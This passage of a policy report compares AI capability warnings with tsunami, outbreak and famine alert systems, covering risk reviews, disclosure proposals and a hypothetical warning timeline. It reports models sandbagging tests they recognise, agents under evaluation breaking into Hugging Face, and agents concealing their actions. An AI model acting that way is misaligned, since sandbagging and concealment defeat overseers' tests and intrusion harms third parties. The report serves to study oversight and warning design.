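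A company can also publish an unwarranted all-clear. Anthropic concluded in a risk report that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developer did not intend. METR reviewed that conclusion in October, in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training.

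If the risk is low because the model's ability is limited, the all-clear may not last, since a more capable model could raise the risk even if nothing else changes. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If Anthropic's monitoring finds little risk, that is therefore weak reassurance, as was the distant tide gauge's reading before the Palu all-clear.

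METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and they made it think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good security reasons to omit them, but without METR's access, readers would not have known that the public report was more reassuring than the full record. Anthropic deserves credit for allowing a review that could embarrass it, but SB 53 does not require companies to admit outside reviewers. The EU code does ask for independent evaluation of the most powerful models, with exceptions, such as when a company cannot find a suitable evaluator.

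### Have AI warnings been false alarms?

Sceptics of these warnings often begin with GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company released only a small version at first, fearing that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. Many headlines called it too dangerous to release. OpenAI published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse.

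Two graduate students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already built and released a model of about the same size in August, using roughly $50,000 worth of computing. Their work showed that a company can hold back a capability only briefly if others can reproduce it cheaply.

Judged by the harm that followed, the warning about GPT-2 was a false alarm, though OpenAI had called the staged release an experiment and had not forecast a disaster. The company was right that the model could write convincing text. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, readers gave articles by the full version an average credibility score of about 6.9 out of 10. Holding the model back for nine months caused little disruption and was reversible, so it was more like clearing a beach than evacuating a town. The lasting damage was to OpenAI's credibility, because people remembered the headline and then saw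 nothing happen.

A harsher charge is that companies exaggerate danger to advertise their products or to win rules that burden smaller rivals. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company had supported SB 53, which exempts firms with revenue below $500 million from its heaviest duties. His reply answers the charge about small rivals fairly well, though a law can still help a large company by making it look responsible.

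The charge that these warnings are advertising is harder to dismiss in general, because a warning that a model is dangerous also implies to customers that it is powerful. Checking each claim is more useful than arguing about motives. The lattice proofs are correct whatever Anthropic hoped to gain from them. The evidence for the withheld weaknesses comes from the confirmations and from the companies' decisions to pause research and restrict what customers could do with their models. They would be unlikely to do that just to advertise.

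Other people can also exaggerate a careful finding. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, listed the July paper on HAWK and AES as an "AI hazard" in a database of AI incidents. The AI-generated entry, OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026), describes a credible risk to Bitcoin's cryptography from AI combined with future quantum computers. Bitcoin does not use HAWK, so the attack on HAWK is not evidence of that risk. If Bitcoin's cryptography is not broken, anyone who counts this as a false alarm should attribute it to the entry, not to Anthropic's researchers.

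On 14 September 2026 President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. He announced an AI task force three weeks later, and in early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

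His own administration then issued the December warning about encryption, so it evidently takes at least some dangers from AI seriously. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes a mathematician who called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare". But confirming the danger to encryption does not confirm that AI could end humanity, which is a very different danger.

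The AI catastrophes people fear most have not happened. This would be true if the warnings were false alarms, as a sceptic might say, but also if the danger were rare or still to come. The GAO's count of tsunami warnings is ambiguous in the same way. Many of the AI warnings also had no date, so nobody can say when they should count as wrong.

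## Which features carry over to AI warnings, and which do not

A tide gauge shows within a day whether a tsunami warning was right, but no instrument can do this for a warning about AI, even one with a date. How AI models differ from waves, viruses and failed harvests affects which parts of the older systems are worth copying.

### A capability is not an event

Most warnings about AI models combine a claim about what the model can do with a claim about the harm that may follow, and either can be wrong while the other is right. A model may be able to break into hospital networks for years without anyone attacking a hospital. OpenAI was right about GPT-2's ability but found no strong evidence of the misuse it had feared.

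A claim that a model has a dangerous ability is in one way easier to check than a famine forecast. Food aid changes the outcome that analysts predicted, but restricting access to a model leaves its abilities intact, so another team can repeat the test months later. The team can do this only if the company has stated what the model did, how often it succeeded and how much help it had. If the company announces only that its model "could pose serious risks", no result can show whether the warning was a hit or a false alarm.

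A tsunami's waves die down within a day or two, but an AI model keeps its capabilities, and other developers usually reach the same level later at lower cost. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argues in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) that defenders should use the time before others catch up to prepare. The danger ends when people have repaired whatever the model could attack, so an all-clear has to describe the repairs.

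### What a test can establish

The share of warnings that prove right depends on how common the danger is, and nobody knows that for AI. Tsunami forecasters can estimate it from two centuries of records of waves in Hawaii. No AI catastrophe has happened, but that is a poor guide to next year because each generation of models can do more than the last. With a test as accurate as the one in the earlier tsunami example, about 69 per cent of warnings would be right if one model in ten were dangerous, but only about 2 per cent if one in a thousand were.

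The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. The cost-loss rule partly resolves this dilemma because officials can use it without knowing the exact odds.

Unlike an earthquake, a language model may behave differently when it is being watched. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) cites research in which advanced models chose to do badly on tests they recognised, a behaviour known as sandbagging. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that a test finds the ability nine times in ten and gives no false positives. After a clean result, the chance falls to 2.4 per cent. If a third of the models with the ability would hide it, the test finds it only six times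 in ten, and the chance after a clean result is about 9 per cent. Repeating the test doesn't help with a model that hides the ability every time, just as more tests with the wrong cartridge didn't help in Bunia.

Testing can also do harm. In the summer of 2026, while OpenAI was evaluating some of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They took more than 17,000 actions before Hugging Face contained the intrusion, according to Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), and OpenAI did not realise for several days that its agents were responsible.

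### Motives and secrecy

The company that finds a dangerous ability has usually built the model and hopes to sell it. A health ministry's incentives are mostly to play down an outbreak, but an AI company has reasons both to exaggerate a danger and to play it down. A warning can advertise the model, while silence avoids delay, regulation and lawsuits. Outsiders can't correct for a bias when they don't know its direction, and donors seem to have guessed the direction wrong for the hunger figures.

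Hiding a capability is also easier than hiding an epidemic, because infected people go to hospitals and cross borders. A model that a company uses only internally may leave no trace outside. The chance of discovery, *d* in the earlier calculation about hidden outbreaks, is then close to zero unless an employee speaks or the model does something visible. Mehta points out that companies often use their most capable models internally first, where regulation is weakest.

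A detailed account of how a model carried out an attack can help the next attacker, whereas a tsunami forecast can't help anyone cause a tsunami. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Canada's AI safety institute recommends publishing an evaluation's aims and methods but withholding sensitive material, such as data on weapons or on ways around a model's safeguards. The IAPS paper adds that a private warning gains time only if hostile people either don't know the ability exists or can't use a model that has it. The companies that found weaknesses in encryption in 2026 withheld their methods for this reason.

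### What the UN panel and the network of institutes can do

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel synthesises existing research in an annual report and shorter briefs, under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). It may not prescribe policy and covers only non-military AI. The resolution gives it no power to inspect a company, demand data or declare an alarm.

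Within those limits the panel has worked quickly. Its preliminary report, released on 1 July 2026, warned that by the time evidence is clear, it may be too late to act (Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026)). A full assessment is due in 2027. On 21 September the panel published a brief on the Hugging Face break-in. The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises two lessons the panel drew. The immediate one is that people overlooked basic security. The more serious one is that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as reassurance. The IPC similarly distinguishes a risk of famine from a projection of one.

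The UN does not review or approve the panel's findings, so the panel has more freedom than an IPC working group that includes government officials. But the panel has no right to see evidence that a company keeps private, and the General Assembly may reconsider its terms in the session that opens in September 2027. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, warns in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies decline when they stop balancing scientific credibility with political legitimacy.

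Government testing institutes have their own network, whose ten members include the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, but not China. In December 2025 it dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its first best-practice guide, NAAIMES (2026), is for outside evaluators and covers topics such as making results comparable and drawing out a model's full ability. The network does not issue alerts. NIST (2026) says the American member will use the discussions to advocate for US interests.

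Shared methods are still useful. Tsunami forecasters can check one seismometer against another because both measure the same thing, and institutes in London and Singapore could check each other's tests if they ran them the same way. But few governments are ready to pass on what they find. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that about a quarter of the countries it assessed have fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, and that fewer than 30 per cent have them for notifying other countries.

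### Proposals for an early warning body

The IAPS proposal draws on interviews with 66 experts and on a practice from cybersecurity, in which a researcher who finds a software flaw tells the maker privately and gives it time to fix the flaw. "Finders", such as company testers and independent researchers, would report dangerous capabilities to a "coordinator", ideally in the US government. The coordinator would sort the reports and send the serious ones to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to act.

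In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a company discovers partway through training that its model can attack critical infrastructure. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, confirms the result, and the company helps the government use the model to find and fix weak points. When a hostile state builds a similar model a year later, its attacks have little effect. This outcome depends on a correct report, a company willing to make it and a year's head start.

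According to the paper, in 2024 nobody had set deadlines, and no one could settle a disagreement between a company and its outside testers about how serious a finding was. Vague definitions could also leave the coordinator flooded with trivial reports while companies withheld important ones. A shorter version, IAPS's *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security*, asked Congress to give the coordinator's job to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. According to Mehta, in July 2026 neither that bureau nor CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, had a mandate to make companies report.

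Mehta keeps the coordinator and adds ideas from the bank rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. A central body could notice patterns that no single company can see, such as the same trick getting around the safeguards of two companies' models within weeks. It would also require stronger safeguards for models with more computing power behind them, more autonomy and a wider reach. Mehta raises the objections that a government could use the reports to spy on companies or punish those it dislikes, that companies could tune their scores, and that precise-looking figures could give false assurance. Mehta's remedies include strict limits on how officials may use the data and a law that expires unless legislators renew it.

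Government abuse is a real danger. On 12 June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take down two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic disputed the decision, saying it was triggered by a narrow way around the models' safeguards, and restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) describes the episode as a "pickup game" in which the two sides made up rules without agreed facts. It proposes a standing centre where companies and intelligence agencies would share classified information, starting with biological threats. Only US citizens could get the necessary clearance, so few people could take part.

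A former head of CISA proposes in the Oman Observer article that company experts and security officials meet every week to consider the most dangerous plausible explanation of recent signals. The article cites the September 11 attacks and the Challenger explosion, where the warning signs look obvious in hindsight. It doesn't count the similar signs that led nowhere, so it can't show how often such a council would be right. The council's weekly records would eventually supply that count if someone checked them against what happened.

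The Beijing-based World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) calls for a system centred on the UN and cites the International Health Regulations as a model. A health treaty can be based on the assumption that no government wants an epidemic, but a government may well want an AI model that can break into foreign networks. It would then have a reason to keep quiet about the model that no health ministry has for keeping quiet about an outbreak.

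### Nine features compared

None of these proposals copies any of the older systems in full. For each feature, the table shows whether the condition that makes it work also holds for AI.

| Feature | Why it works for other hazards | Does that hold for AI? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published graded thresholds | Surveyors measure the same things everywhere | Only partly; developers can train on published tests | Needs change |
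| Standing review panel | Reviewers are independent and can see the evidence | Yes, if companies give full access | Carries over |
| Right to act on unofficial reports | Outbreaks become visible to outsiders | For released models, but rarely for internal ones | Needs change |
| Protection for those who report | People with early knowledge fear punishment | Yes, and fewer people have the knowledge | Carries over |
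| Second issuer with separate funding | It can reach the evidence another way | No, while the company controls access | Needs change |
| Provisional bulletins with set times for revision | Better evidence arrives on a known timetable | Yes, if someone commits to do the tests | Carries over |
| Separating the forecaster from the authority that acts | The forecaster loses nothing if people act | Not while companies judge their own models | Needs change |
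| Public score of past warnings | Events occur often enough to count | No | Does not carry over |
| Pre-agreed actions | Neither side can change the trigger later | Yes for cheap steps, if a law or contract fixes them | Carries over |

### Thresholds and reviewers

Publishing the IPC's malnutrition threshold doesn't change a child's weight, but publishing an AI test can affect a model's score, because the questions may end up in its training data. Companies can publish their warning levels and the kind of evidence each requires, while outside testers keep the questions secret. The EU code of practice asks for risk tiers based on measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that no current model has reached, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). A spare level at the top would avoid the difficulty WHO had with Ebola in 2026, when the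 epidemic kept growing but the alarm level stayed the same.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which concerns a possible government-led AI project, recommends a wide gap between the capabilities that developers must report and those that would pause their work. If a report has few immediate consequences, a company has less reason to understate the result. Without the gap, AI test scores could bunch just below the threshold, as the hunger figures did. Mehta would change the requirements as the industry advances, to make them harder to game. But if the levels moved, outsiders couldn't easily tell whether a model had become safer or the standard had changed. A fixed scale with new levels added at the top seems better for public warnings.

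The cryptographers who reviewed Anthropic's lattice results in two weeks showed that a review panel can work for AI findings. They could judge a written proof, but reviewers of a capability test also need the model itself, its logs and an account of how hard the testers tried. Mehta's measure of testing effort multiplies each evaluator's hours by weights for independence and access. Full access to a model's internals has a weight of 1, and ordinary customer access has a weight of 0.2. So 1,000 hours by a fully independent team with ordinary access count as only 200. Mehta calls the weights illustrative, but a panel that published even a rough figure like this would show how far to trust a clean result.

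The panel should also examine some results that companies judged below the threshold, preferably chosen at random. Otherwise, like the IPC's Famine Review Committee, it would catch false alarms better than misses.

### Getting reports out of companies

WHO's right to use rumours is valuable because doctors, relatives and journalists can see an outbreak. Outsiders can also see what a released model does, and the victim of an attack may notice it before the developer, as Hugging Face did. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) therefore recommends compulsory reports from developers and voluntary reports from users. There may be no rumours about models used only inside a company, so a coordinator would need the right to question the company without a tip, and a deadline for the reply.

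Most early reports will have to come from employees, who may face the kind of pressure that the Wuhan police put on Li Wenliang. The IAPS paper found no whistleblower protection for them in 2024, and many had signed non-disclosure agreements. California's SB 53 has since protected some employees who assess or manage these risks, though outside contractors may not qualify. Testers could also commit a crime by prompting a model until it reveals nuclear secrets, or by making a banned substance to check that the model's instructions work. Hersman adds that passing on weapons-related findings may breach export controls, which makes silence the safer choice for a company.

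Companies need some protection too, because others will have noticed that Anthropic's models spent 18 days offline. Under the EU code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Hersman goes further and wants a firewall that stops officials from using shared data for punishment. This could shelter a reckless company, so the law should protect the act of reporting but let investigators prove misconduct from other evidence.

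### Independent forecasters

FEWS NET could keep reporting on Ethiopia without the government's agreement, but a second AI tester with its own budget still needs access to the company's model, so the company can stop both testers by closing access. Any laboratory can test a model that anyone can download, but for other models, separate funding helps only if the law gives the second tester a right of access. It would also help to put the two testers in different countries, though Britain was only partly a second source on the weaknesses in encryption, because it had learned of them from the Americans.

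The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center issues forecasts and loses nothing if they close shops. National officials decide whether to evacuate, and they answer to the people they move. AI companies both assess the dangers of their own models and decide how to respond. The US government also seems to have done both when it took down Anthropic's models in June 2026. A separate forecaster could have published an assessment of how serious the weakness was before the government decided. The NSA would be a poor choice for that role because its jobs conflict.

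Separation can also leave a warning with nobody to act on it, as happened with the alert from Mongbwalu. The former CISA head proposes sending every weekly assessment to one senior White House official, who could order more testing or call an emergency response. That would work for a single country as long as someone other than that official writes the assessment.

### Bulletins, agreed actions and scores

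Tsunami forecasts improve as new readings arrive, but evidence about a model improves only when somebody runs another test. A provisional AI notice should therefore name the next test, the people who will run it and the date of the next bulletin. Issuing that bulletin within days or weeks is usually soon enough, though a model already on the internet outside its developer's control would need a faster schedule.

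Aid agencies in Bangladesh had agreed on the trigger and the funding before the flood, but AI companies can rewrite their own promises. Mehta notes that Anthropic's early safety policy included commitments to pause, which its 2026 rewrite replaced with roadmaps and risk reports. A commitment made to a regulator or customer and written into law or a contract would be harder to drop.

A warning should automatically trigger only steps that cause little disruption. The IAPS paper lists several, including restricting access to the model, protecting it from theft and checking whether similar models have the same ability. Automatically triggering more disruptive steps can backfire. Mehta warns that if strict rules apply only once a company reaches a milestone, companies may race to cross it sooner or conceal their progress. Long pauses should depend on a panel's judgement as well as a score.

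Scores of past warnings need outcomes to count, and AI has produced too few disasters to fill even one row of the table of hits, misses and false alarms. What analysts can score is forecasts of test results, using the Brier score, the average of

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives an event an 80 per cent chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower is better. Always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, which closed to entries on 30 November 2026, used this score to judge predictions of whether AI systems would answer test questions correctly. Companies could publish forecasts of which threshold their next model will reach, and anyone could score them. Good scores would show that a company understands its tests, but would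 reveal nothing about how often disasters follow.

### A hypothetical notice, from test result to all-clear

In an invented example, a company tests a new model on 40 copies of the control software that water utilities use, and the model takes control of 14 without human help. The company must report any result of five or more and pause the release at 20 or more, so it has to report this result but does not have to pause.

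| Day | What happens | What a national warning office publishes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company gets the test result | Nothing |
| 1 | It tells the office and the software's maker; the office warns utilities privately | Nothing |
| 3 | The office issues its first notice | A provisional warning, with the date of the next bulletin |
| 14 | An institute in another country finishes repeating the test, and a review panel checks its work | Confirmation or withdrawal |
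| 45 | The maker releases a repair | Advice to install it |
| 90 | The notice expires | An all-clear or a renewal |

In the first notice, the office says that a model took control of 14 of 40 copies in the company's own test, that no outside team has repeated the result, and that the office knows of no real attack. It estimates the chance of a successful attack in the next 90 days at 3 to 10 per cent. It advises utilities to switch off any remote access they don't need, and leaves out how the model got in.

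Switching off remote access would cost the utilities $10 million and prevent $400 million of harm if an attack occurred. Under the cost-loss rule, they should act when the chance of an attack is above 2.5 per cent. The office's whole range of estimates is above that figure, so the utilities don't have to wait for experts to agree on a number.

The institute gets the same model, full access and 20 fresh copies of the software. The office has announced in advance that it will withdraw the warning if the model takes control of two copies or fewer. If the model's true success rate is 35 per cent, as in the first test, there is only about a 1 per cent chance that the office will withdraw the warning. If the company's result was a fluke and the true rate is 5 per cent, the chance is about 92 per cent.

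If the model succeeds only once, the office withdraws the notice but keeps it on its website, and records a false alarm about the capability. The utilities have been inconvenienced for less than two weeks. The panel still has to consider whether the model was hiding its ability, so the office announces that the result "was not reproduced" and does not call the model safe.

Suppose instead that the model succeeds seven times. The office confirms the warning and keeps the advice to utilities in force. By day 80, 95 per cent of them have installed the repair, and the model fails against all 20 repaired copies in a new test. This doesn't prove that the repair is perfect, because a model that succeeds 14 per cent of the time would still fail all 20 attempts in about one such test in 20. The office tells utilities that have installed the repair that they can restore remote access, and tells the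 other 5 per cent to keep theirs off. It adds that the model can probably still find flaws in other software.

If only half the utilities had installed the repair by day 90, the office would renew the notice for another 90 days. If its staff did nothing, the notice would still expire, but the website would label it "expired without review" so that nobody mistook the expiry for an all-clear.
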